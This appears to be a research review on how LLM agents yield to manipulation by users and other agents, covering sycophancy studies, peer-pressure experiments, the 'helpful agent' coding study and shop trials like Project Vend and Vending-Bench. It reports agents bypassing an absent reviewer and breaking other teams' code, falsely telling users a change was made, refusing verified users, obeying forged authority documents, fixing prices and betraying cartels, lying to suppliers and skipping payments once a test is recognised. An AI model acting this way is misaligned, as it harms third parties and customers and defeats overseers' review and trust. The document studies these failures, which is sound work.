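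To compare agents, we need to separate how well they distinguish right from wrong challenges and how readily they give in. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, does this with two numbers. Suppose an agent concedes to a proportion H of the challenges that are right and a proportion F of those that are wrong. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

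The function z converts a proportion into a distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations of a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.84 for 20%.

In this framework, each challenge convinces the agent to some degree, and the agent concedes once its conviction passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d', measures how much more convincing the agent finds correct challenges than wrong ones. It is zero if the agent can't tell them apart. Bias, c, describes the threshold. It is negative if the agent gives in easily and positive if it is stubborn.

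The table compares two agents with the same sensitivity but opposite biases, and a third that never concedes. The last two columns show how often each agent decides correctly, depending on how many challenges are right.

| Agent | Concedes to right challenges | Concedes to wrong challenges | d' | c | Right decisions if half the challenges are right | Right decisions if one in ten is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
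| Yielding | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 | 60% | 44% |
| Stubborn | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | +0.55 | 60% | 76% |
| Never concedes | 0% | 0% | – | – | 50% | 90% |

If most challenges come from adversaries, the stubborn agent does much better than the yielding one, and the agent that never listens does best, though neither has better judgement than the yielding agent. A remedy that only makes an agent more stubborn will therefore look successful in a mostly adversarial test, and the harm will appear only when the agent works with honest partners.

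### Pressure from users

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) used these measures to test seven models. For each model, they first found questions it consistently answered correctly and others to which it consistently gave the same wrong answer. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer to the first group and the right answer to the second. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or named a textbook. The textbook was real only when the user was right, but the model could not look it up, and the user never explained what it said.

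| Model | Disagreement: concedes when user is wrong | Concedes when user is right | d' | Textbook: concedes when user is wrong | Concedes when user is right | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% | 40% | 1.63 | 14% | 70% | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 46% | 1.64 | 14% | 67% | 1.50 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% | 83% | 0.89 | 78% | 86% | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% | 84% | 0.85 | 81% | 91% | 0.44 |
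| Ministral 3 3B | 74% | 90% | 0.62 | 74% | 86% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 79% | 0.68 | 97% | 93% | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 99% | – | 96% | 98% | – |

Only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling good advice from manipulation. Llama gave in to almost everyone, so its d', which measures this ability, can't be estimated reliably. Llama changed only 4% of its correct answers when the user just asked it to double-check, so it wasn't giving in simply because it was unsure of them.

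Citing a textbook made five models more likely to concede, and it made DeepSeek and the three Ministral models worse at telling good advice from manipulation. DeepSeek conceded slightly more often when the cited book was invented than when it was real, although the difference could be due to chance.

Conceding more often can improve a model's decisions. If half of all users were right, GPT-6 Luna Pro's share of right decisions would rise from about 68% to 78% when users named a textbook, because the model conceded too rarely when they merely disagreed. DeepSeek's share would fall from about 62% to 48%.

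Forceful wording added little. When the user's messages grew stronger over three turns, models were almost always most likely to give in to the first message. The GPT-6 models found stronger statements less persuasive. Repetition worked better on them. GPT-6 Luna conceded to 25% of wrong users who kept repeating the same demand, compared with 4% of those who simply disagreed, but the users who repeated themselves also had up to five attempts instead of three.

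The d' values reflect more than judgement. The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder than those it gets right, and the model may recognise a real textbook from its training.

### Giving in on answers and on actions

Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents. A user wanted to change the email address on an account, which the policy allowed only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. The user applied similar kinds of pressure whether or not the identity check had succeeded.

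Five of the seven models never broke the policy in the 960 conversations each had without a valid check, and they carried out at least 98% of the verified requests. One of the five was Llama, which had given up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. A model's tendency to give up correct answers therefore did not predict whether it would break the policy.

This doesn't necessarily mean agents are more careful with actions than with words. The support agent had a clear rule and a trustworthy message that settled whether the rule applied, while the models answering questions had neither. A support agent that had to judge for itself whether a customer deserved a refund might yield much more often. The study also used only one kind of request.

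The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke the policy mostly after the user claimed authority. In scenarios it had handled correctly without pressure, it made the change in 36% of the conversations where an unverified user claimed expertise, and in at most 5% under any other kind of pressure. Ministral 8B broke the policy in only 1.3% of conversations without a valid check, but it also refused half of the requests from verified users, and in another 20% of cases it told them it had changed the address when it hadn't.

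### Users and peers

These results involve users, and agents may respond differently to other agents. An agent is supposed to serve its user, who may know things about their own situation that the agent doesn't. An agent that treated its user with the suspicion a rival deserves would be hard to correct. Most of the messages in the question study also ended with a request to change the answer, so an agent that complied may have been following an instruction without believing the new answer. An agent has no such duty to obey a rival negotiator or an unknown teammate, so giving in to one is clearer evidence of misplaced trust.

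Peers can also outnumber the agent. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer a question, read the answers of six simulated peers, and answer again. In the comparison condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

| Peers' answers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
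|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong, with the same answer | 62.9% | – |
| All right | – | 51.5% |

Unanimously wrong peers harmed a model more than unanimously right peers helped it. Having more room to get worse than to improve doesn't explain the difference, because the harm was 56% of the maximum possible and the benefit only 28%. But the questions a model initially got wrong were probably harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge, and the peers gave no reasons that might have helped the model understand them.

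The models behind the average also differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B switched to its peers' answer almost every time, whether that answer was right or wrong. Gemma 2 9B switched much less often, which gave it some protection from wrong answers but hardly any benefit from right ones. It abandoned 18% of its right answers when all its peers were wrong, and corrected only 5% of its wrong answers when they were all right.

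Agreement among six peers is strong evidence if each worked out the answer independently and is as capable as the agent. It is worthless if one adversary controls all six, and the agents had no way to tell whether one did. Giving one of the mixed peers a title such as "team leader" had a smaller effect, raising harmful changes from 15.6% to 20.6%.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that peers' influence depends on their social group as well as on what they say. An adversary may therefore gain influence by claiming to belong to the right group.

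### Recognising a speaker's motives

An agent that can't check a claim can still ask why someone is making it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models' judgements with a mathematical model of a rational listener. It assumes that a speaker recommends whatever has the highest value of:

λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

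λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker weights the listener's payoff by λ and their own by 1 − λ. Suppose an investment would lose the listener $100 and earn the speaker a $1,000 commission. At λ = 0.5, the weighted total is +$450, so the speaker recommends it. At λ = 0.95, the total is −$45, so the speaker doesn't. If the second speaker recommends an investment, that is therefore good evidence that it is better than this one. The first speaker's recommendation is weaker evidence, because that speaker would recommend this one too.

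Wu and colleagues gave models recommendations about finance, property and medicine from speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and what they stood to earn. They also asked how much the model trusted each speaker and how attractive it thought the payment was, and used these answers to calculate how a rational listener would respond. The responses of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the rational listener's, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations were lower for models that reason before answering, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

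The researchers then used transcripts of 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19 for the three models. Reminding the models to consider the channel's motives helped, but the highest correlation was only 0.31. Longer transcripts generally produced worse results, which suggests that the extra details distracted the models.

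Part of the drop may simply reflect a narrow range of motives, which lowers a correlation. Every channel was advertising for money, so the motives probably varied much less than between, say, an unpaid friend and a stranger on a $1,000 commission. The models are also old by now. Still, an adversarial agent's sales pitch will look more like a sponsorship segment than a one-sentence description of who is being paid what.

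### When checking is worth the cost

A vigilant agent also has to decide when to check, because checking takes time and money. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which an agent works with partners that make mistakes but are not malicious. At each of three stages, the agent can rely on a partner, test it, help it or take over the work. The prompt states all the costs and probabilities, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step.

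GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%, and they often checked too much. In 32 scenarios where testing a partner first was not worth the cost, Claude Sonnet 5 tested anyway in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all models, more than half of the needless tests could not have reduced later costs even if the tests had been free.

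The models usually noticed how their partners performed but did not always respond sensibly. In one scenario, the best policy was to keep the basic contract if the partner succeeded and switch to one that paid for performance if the partner failed. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5 instead bought the performance contract after a success and an even more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. Robinson and colleagues' agents, by contrast, protected themselves too little. In both studies, the models judged their partners better than they acted on those judgements.

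An agent can use a partner's past advice to decide how much to trust it only if the agent learns how that advice turned out. People also have trouble without this information. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who did not see the correct answers found assistants that were always wrong as persuasive as assistants that were always right.

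## Helpfulness and harmlessness training as a cause

Robinson and colleagues found that agents rated malicious advice poorly when asked, yet followed it during the tasks. One explanation is that post-training unintentionally taught them to treat an adversary as they would a user.

### Two mechanisms

Post-training could make agents easier to exploit by teaching compliance. A model rewarded for doing what users ask and agreeing with them may learn to accept claims and requests from anyone. Such an agent would likely believe false claims it could have checked, and do things for other agents without getting anything in return. It would likely lose much less to a partner that can only make moves or send numbers, because that partner gives it no claims or requests to accept. It would likely also accept more true claims, since the habit doesn't depend on whether the speaker is right.

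Post-training could also teach a model to avoid conflict. Developers discourage models from harming people, which might make an agent reluctant to refuse, retaliate or walk away, even when it knows that its partner is cheating. Such an agent would probably forgive open defections and accept losing deals whether or not its partner talks to it. It would also be unlikely to lie or defect first, because that would hurt its partner.

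Some results count against conflict avoidance as a general explanation. None of the 25 models that Affonso tested cooperated after more than 24.1% of defections, and the informed bargainers in the grocery trials regularly misled their partners without being told to. Conflict avoidance fits the results from groups better, since models seldom paid to punish free-riders and Rehm's fishing agents almost never approved an expulsion.

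Harmlessness training also teaches models to refuse some requests. In Robinson and colleagues' web navigation task, where the goal was to download a pirated game, Grok 4.5 sometimes refused to take part unless the researchers presented the task as a game. If post-training makes agents reluctant to refuse, it must do so only for requests that don't look dangerous, such as asking for a lower price.

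### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with people at the expense of accuracy. It could arise from training on human feedback, or preference training. If people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, the model learns to agree.

In the best-known study of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found it in assistants from several model families and traced part of it to preference data in which people favoured agreeable-sounding answers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises that study and extends the idea to negotiation. It suggests that an agreeable agent may concede too early or accept the other side's framing even if it can reason well enough to do better.

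Robinson and colleagues similarly conjecture that models rewarded for satisfying requests, including requests based on misinformation, may have learned to leave the other party's intentions out of their reasoning. Anthropic suspects that training had a similar effect on an agent that lost money running a small shop. But Robinson and colleagues tested only finished models, so they could not tell which stage of training was responsible.

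*Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, a 2026 paper by Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, uses ideas from linguistics to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Accommodation means accepting what a speaker takes for granted so that the conversation can continue. If someone asks which of two miracle cures works faster, an answer that picks one accommodates the assumption that both work. People do this all the time, so a model could have learned it from their writing before any preference training.

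Sycophancy research also mostly concerns users, and a model might learn to please them and still bargain hard with everyone else.

### The helpful agent problem

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) provides better evidence about how agents treat one another. In its main experiment, two agents called Alice and Bob work on a shared codebase for 12 tasks in a row. Each agent has its own task, files and score. Alice's tasks require a change to one of Bob's files, which the software prevents her from editing. Both agents have instructions to send such changes to a reviewer.

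After two tasks, the reviewer stops responding. Bob can still edit the file, but making Alice's change would bypass the review. Nobody tells Bob to help, helping doesn't improve Bob's score, and Alice never gets a chance to help Bob in return.

Five of the ten remaining tasks contained a trap, in which the obvious change would break an absent team's software. In one, Alice's service needed a page size of 1,000, but the shared limit was 100. Raising the shared limit would change it for every service, while adding a separate limit for Alice's service would affect nobody else. Every trap had a safe alternative like this.

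The table shows the results when neither of the first two tasks contained a trap.

| Model | Tasks with a favour | Favours that Alice requested only from the reviewer | Favours on trap tasks that did harm | Tasks where Bob openly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.2% | 45.0% | 49.7% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 89.4% | 70.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.2% | 28.2% | 75.2% | 0.2% |
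| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 22.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

In another version, the first two tasks did contain traps, and the agents could see the reviewer reject harmful changes. Favours by the first three models then did harm less often, in 25% to 52% of trap tasks with a favour. The researchers also ran a version on real open-source projects, without absent teams. Agents did favours more often there, in 70% of tasks overall and 89% with Claude, which had done the fewest in the main experiment.

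In the main experiment, Bob granted 51% of Alice's direct requests and openly refused at most about 3%. In the other cases, Bob did nothing or approved the change without making it. We would expect this from an agent that avoids conflict, though an agent concentrating on its own work might also leave a message unanswered.

Choudhury and colleagues then changed the rules for GPT-6 Luna, which did favours in 86% of tasks in a comparable run. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced the rate to 61%. Alice stopped asking Bob, but Bob still acted on requests it saw in the shared channel. Removing that channel reduced the rate to 20%, and telling agents to edit only what their own tasks required reduced it to zero.

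The researchers also tried to make the favours safer, on a set of tasks that all contained traps. A penalty for harming absent teams reduced the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, and slightly reduced the number of favours. Telling agents which earlier changes had broken something reduced the harmful share to 20.7%, while favours became more common. So the agents had done some of the harm unknowingly, not because they put Alice's wishes above everyone else's interests.

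### Help that costs the helper something

The absent teams bear the losses here. Bob is not exploited, since Alice is not an adversary and Bob passed the tests for its own task 98% of the time. However, an adversary could use Bob's habit to get a harmful change past an absent reviewer, perhaps without asking Bob directly.

GPT-6 Luna did fewer favours when they took up a larger share of Bob's turns. It did favours in 86% of tasks when Bob had 15 turns per task, 43% when Bob had eight, and none when Bob had four. When the instructions told Bob to help if possible, the four-turn rate rose to 87%, so four turns were enough to help.

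Bob was therefore less willing to help when helping competed with its own work. Every concession in a price negotiation reduces the agent's own surplus, so a habit of doing favours that take little effort may explain little about why agents concede. Choudhury and colleagues say it is hard to tell why the agents were so benevolent. They tested only finished models, so the habit of helping could come from any stage of training.

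### Other possible causes

Every model in Affonso's study had gone through post-training, yet some cooperated most of the time and others almost never did. Affonso suspects that developers' different training methods are responsible but says the data aren't enough to identify the cause. So at most, some kinds of post-training make agents too cooperative.

A model that gives in to users in conversation may still follow its policy when it acts. In Basta and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B gave in to almost every user who disputed its answers but never broke the account policy. A general habit of compliance should have affected both behaviors, unless a clear policy overrides it. If a clear policy does override it, the habit would matter most in negotiations, where the instructions rarely settle what to accept.

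Agents can also concede because they bargain badly. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a model not yet trained in negotiation was buying an item listed at $275, with a target price of $209. It opened at $209 and eventually paid the full $275. After training, the model held out longer and chose its concessions more carefully. Its original behaviour might have come from a lack of bargaining skill, even though it looks like agreeableness.

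Rewards for making deals can have a similar effect. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), models first learned to imitate examples of bargaining, which made them selective about deals. Reinforcement learning then pushed them towards closing deals, even though they were not rewarded for being pleasant.

Pretraining is another possible source of cooperative behaviour. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) gave Llama 3 8B a prisoner's dilemma and measured, after each of its 32 layers, which move would be more likely if the computation stopped there. Defection was more likely throughout the first 24 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end, before the final layer reduced it to 39%.

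Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that the late swing towards cooperation was present before instruction tuning, which only adjusted it, whereas earlier researchers had attributed GPT-4's cooperation to preference training. The swing also depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves when the moves had these names, but did so in only 36% to 52% of rounds when the moves were called Circle and Square. A model may have learned from ordinary text that cooperating is good, and that association might not affect its behaviour in a negotiation where the word never comes up.

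The larger models, even those that always cooperated with one another, retaliated before a defector could exploit them for long. When they played Llama 3 8B, which defected almost every time, they cooperated in at most about three of 50 rounds.

### Comparing base and post-trained models

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Coopshift*. They tested three versions from each of seven families of open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds and could see up to the last 40. The table shows how often they cooperated, averaged over the seven families.

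| Game | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteering for a task that needs one person | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joining a project that needs several people | 87% | 76% | 78% |

On average, post-training made the models less cooperative in each of these games. If developers were training models to cooperate excessively, we would expect post-training to make them more cooperative.

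However, some of the base models hardly seem to have been playing. The next table shows each family's cooperation in two of the games.

| Family | Public goods: base | Public goods: final version | Shared resource: base | Shared resource: final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 36% | 100% | 10% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 4% | 91% | 22% |
| Tülu 3 | 98% | 30% | 84% | 30% |
| Zephyr | 48% | 89% | 63% | 31% |
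| InternLM2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 38% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 41% | 26% | 23% |
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 13% | 48% | 9% |

In the public goods game, the first three base models contributed almost every time, however much it cost them, so they may just have favoured one answer. These three families account for the whole average decline. In the other four, the final version contributed more than the base model. The shared-resource result is more convincing because cooperation fell in all seven families.

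Most of the decline came with supervised fine-tuning, whereas sycophancy research points to preference training. Preference training, which comes later, changed average cooperation by no more than about 7 points in any of these games. When models made a single choice with no history, it raised contributions to the public good by 8.6 points, but the gain disappeared over 200 rounds.

Showing models up to 40 previous rounds instead of two also lowered cooperation, by 1 point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points in the final versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that post-training may change how readily models stop cooperating after a defection and how readily they resume. If post-trained models withhold cooperation for longer after a defection, that is the opposite of what conflict avoidance predicts.

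Two results suggest that post-training can instead make models easier to exploit. One comes from the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty. With one set of payoffs, a player who claims 8 against a partner's 9 receives 9.7, and the partner receives 6.3. High claims are therefore good for both players if they match, but easy to undercut. On a scale from the lowest allowed claim (0) to the highest (100), base models averaged 40 and their post-trained versions averaged 62, so post-training seems to have left them more exposed to a greedy partner.

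The researchers also tested Nemotron-Cascade at more of its training stages. The model became more cooperative after reinforcement learning for following instructions. This result comes closest to showing that rewarding compliance makes a model more cooperative, but it is based on one training stage in one model family.

The comparison is weak evidence about exploitability, because the models played only copies of themselves and could not talk. The model families were also trained on different material for different purposes. DeepSeekMath's reinforcement learning, for example, used maths problems and was not meant to produce a pleasant assistant. The study therefore tests post-training in general rather than helpfulness or harmlessness training.

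Affonso also cites experiments on moral choices in which preference training made models more biased towards inaction than their base versions. The bias was 45 percentage points in the models and 5 in people. This bias could make an agent slow to punish or expel a cheat, but also slow to grant favours.

Published experiments may not yet have compared how base and post-trained versions of the same model fare against an adversary. For now, training models to comply is a plausible partial cause of their misplaced trust in what partners say. The case that training makes them avoid conflict is weaker, since many post-trained models readily retaliate when they can see a defection.

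### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could give four copies of one base model the same basic fine-tuning, so that all of them can follow the rules and answer in the right format. They would then leave one copy as it is, reward the second for complying and agreeing, reward the third for avoiding harm and conflict, and reward the fourth for both. Training each version several times would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

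Before they meet an adversary, the versions should all be able to calculate their own profit and should earn about the same with an honest partner. Otherwise, a version that is bad at arithmetic could look too trusting. The moves should have neutral names and be listed in a random order, so that neither a word like "cooperate" nor a preference for the first option affects the result.

Every version would then face the same partners. Some partners would defect silently, some would defect and make excuses, some would make false claims that the agent could check, and honest ones would make true claims that it could check. The two mechanisms would produce different changes relative to the version with no further training.

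| Further training | Silent defector | Defector with excuses | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance and agreement | No change | Forgives more | Believes more | Believes more |
| Avoiding harm and conflict | Forgives more | Forgives more | Believes no more, but may give in anyway | No change |

The researchers should also train a new opponent against each version, as Piche and colleagues did with their frozen targets, because a fixed set of partners might miss a weakness specific to one version. If all four versions still lost about the same amount to these opponents, the cause would probably be pretraining or basic fine-tuning, and changing the preference data would do little to protect the agent.

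## Field trials and incidents

A few companies have had an agent run a shop for weeks among people who enjoy tricking it. Laboratory experiments can't show what happens in that setting. The trials can show that a failure happens under real conditions, but not how often it would happen elsewhere, because the customers were unusual and chose how hard to push. They also rarely show why a failure happened, because the companies changed the model, its instructions and its tools at the same time. In the best-known trials, people rather than other agents manipulated the agent.

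### A shop run by Claude

In spring 2025, Anthropic let an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

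The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions, but customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and others used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

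These concessions count as exploitation. The agent had been told to make a profit, and it could have refused them without having to detect a lie.

Other losses had little to do with manipulation. The steepest came when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online. Eagerness to please customers can't explain passing up that order, so poor business sense must explain part of the result.

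Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to agree to requests immediately. The trial could not test this, because it included no version of the model without that training. The company also blamed a lack of tools and of careful prompts.

Overload is another possible cause. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the vending agent was very good at a single task but "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. Most laboratory negotiations involve one conversation at a time, so they would not reveal losses from overload.

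### Adding a supervisor

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase, in which the shopkeeper agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

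After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the full price of an item rather than part of it. The chief executive denied more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

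A supervisor adds the most protection if it makes different mistakes from the agent it supervises. If each would approve 30% of manipulative requests and their mistakes were independent, only 9% would get past both. If they fell for the same tricks, 30% would. Anthropic's two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. When an employee suggested a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

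A second copy of a model can sometimes be a useful check. The fixer in McAllister and colleagues' coding teams ran on the same model as the saboteur and still repaired the saboteur's code, but it had a tester's report to work from. The chief executive agent had no comparable evidence of whether a customer deserved a refund.

Anthropic had more success with a simple procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, the shopkeeper had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

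The employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which may explain part of the improvement. Some moved on to other tricks. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and the shopkeeper accepted this without evidence. It later announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business, and the organisers had to take back control.

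### The newsroom trial

As its staff lost interest, Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the setups from both phases. Toohey (2025) reports in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* that the agent was more than $1,000 in the red at the end of the three weeks.

According to Futurism's *King Claudius*, the agent began a giveaway, meant to last a few hours, as an experiment in supply and demand without prices. A staff member then convinced it that ever charging for goods violated the newspaper's policy, and prices soon dropped to zero. Other staff persuaded it to sell more than snacks, and it ordered wine, a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

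This time the chief executive intervened and stopped the free promotion. A reporter responded with forged documents in which "the board" suspended the chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales.

A stricter supervisor would not be enough to stop a forgery like this, because the forgery undermines the supervisor's authority. A shopkeeper agent that accepts a customer's document as genuine no longer has a reason to obey the chief executive. The agents need a source of authority that customers can't write to, such as the system message that confirmed users' identities in Basta and colleagues' customer-support test.

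The reporters had weeks to try different tricks and could build on one another's successes, much like the automated searches for profitable messages, so the $1,000 loss is not an estimate of what an ordinary shop would lose. Because the reporters were people, the trial is only indirect evidence about adversarial co-agents, although another agent could have sent the same messages and forged the same documents.

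### Stronger and weaker agents with real goods

In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, agents represented both buyers and sellers. The market shows how much a stronger agent can gain from a weaker one, although nobody planted an adversary in it. Anthropic ran four versions at once. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

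For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. As in the laboratory negotiations, a low opening price seems to have hurt the seller without anyone needing to lie.

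Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices once Anthropic took account of what the owners had asked for. An owner therefore could not easily make up for a weak agent by giving it tougher instructions.

The employees exchanged goods only for the deals made in one version where Opus represented everyone, so nobody lost money by having Haiku. Participants judged the outcomes of the other versions without knowing which version was real, and they barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave deals an average of 4.05 when Opus had represented them and 4.06 when Haiku had. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

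People who can't tell that they got a bad deal won't complain about it. Publicly known incidents therefore probably overrepresent spectacular failures, like free PlayStations, relative to small losses spread over many transactions.

### Acting on another agent's word

Agents can also make false claims of authority to one another. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent reasoned against taking an unauthorised action, but took it after another agent sent a message claiming authorisation.

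The case shows that an agent's correct judgement does not always protect it, as Robinson and colleagues found with malicious advice. The agent might have changed its decision without the message, so the case doesn't prove that the message caused the action. One incident also isn't enough to estimate how often other agents reject such messages.

### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the vending business, which has produced the longest series of contests between agents. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, they know that their rivals are AI agents but not which models they are.

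Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, describes a July 2026 round in which three competitors were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the other two agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so undercutting rivals by one cent can win most of the sales. If three machines share the customers equally at $2.15, each makes an average of about 22 cents per customer across the whole market. A machine that gets all of them at $2.14 makes 64 cents per customer. Its rivals can recover by matching the price, so they are exploited only if they keep to the agreement after they could have seen the new price. The agreement was also a cartel, so an agent that kept to it would have cooperated with its rivals at customers' expense.

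Breaking agreements did not reliably increase earnings. Sol finished the round with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus broke 11 truces across all runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five earlier games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable finished behind both models.

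In September, the competitors did not collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives each model's balance both alone and in competition.

| Model | Balance when running alone | Balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games, but it also earned the most when run without rivals, so its lead probably reflects better shopkeeping more than skill at exploiting the other two agents. The agents did cheat their simulated suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about the terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

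Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about 30 times as much money as Opus 4.7 had. In one run, it spent more than $9,000 on a "membership". Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices but no longer used its predecessors' other deceptive tactics. These results might suggest that training a model to behave better also makes it more gullible.

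Opus 4.8's apparent trust in suppliers may have come from a memory problem, since an agent that forgets a supplier's earlier behaviour can look trusting. The model also often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did much better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled up the model's context, so it had to compress its history more often and forgot more.

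Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that its vending-machine test was a simulation and even recalled the paper describing it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. This was partly right, because the test does include dishonest suppliers and ones that go out of business. But the model came twelfth. It haggled weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale discounts. Its suspicion may have contributed to the result, though the article does not separate this effect from that of poor bargaining.

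Agents can also treat their partners differently when they recognise a test. In the June games, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were only part of the simulation. Results from the Arena may therefore overstate how readily these models would cheat a real partner.

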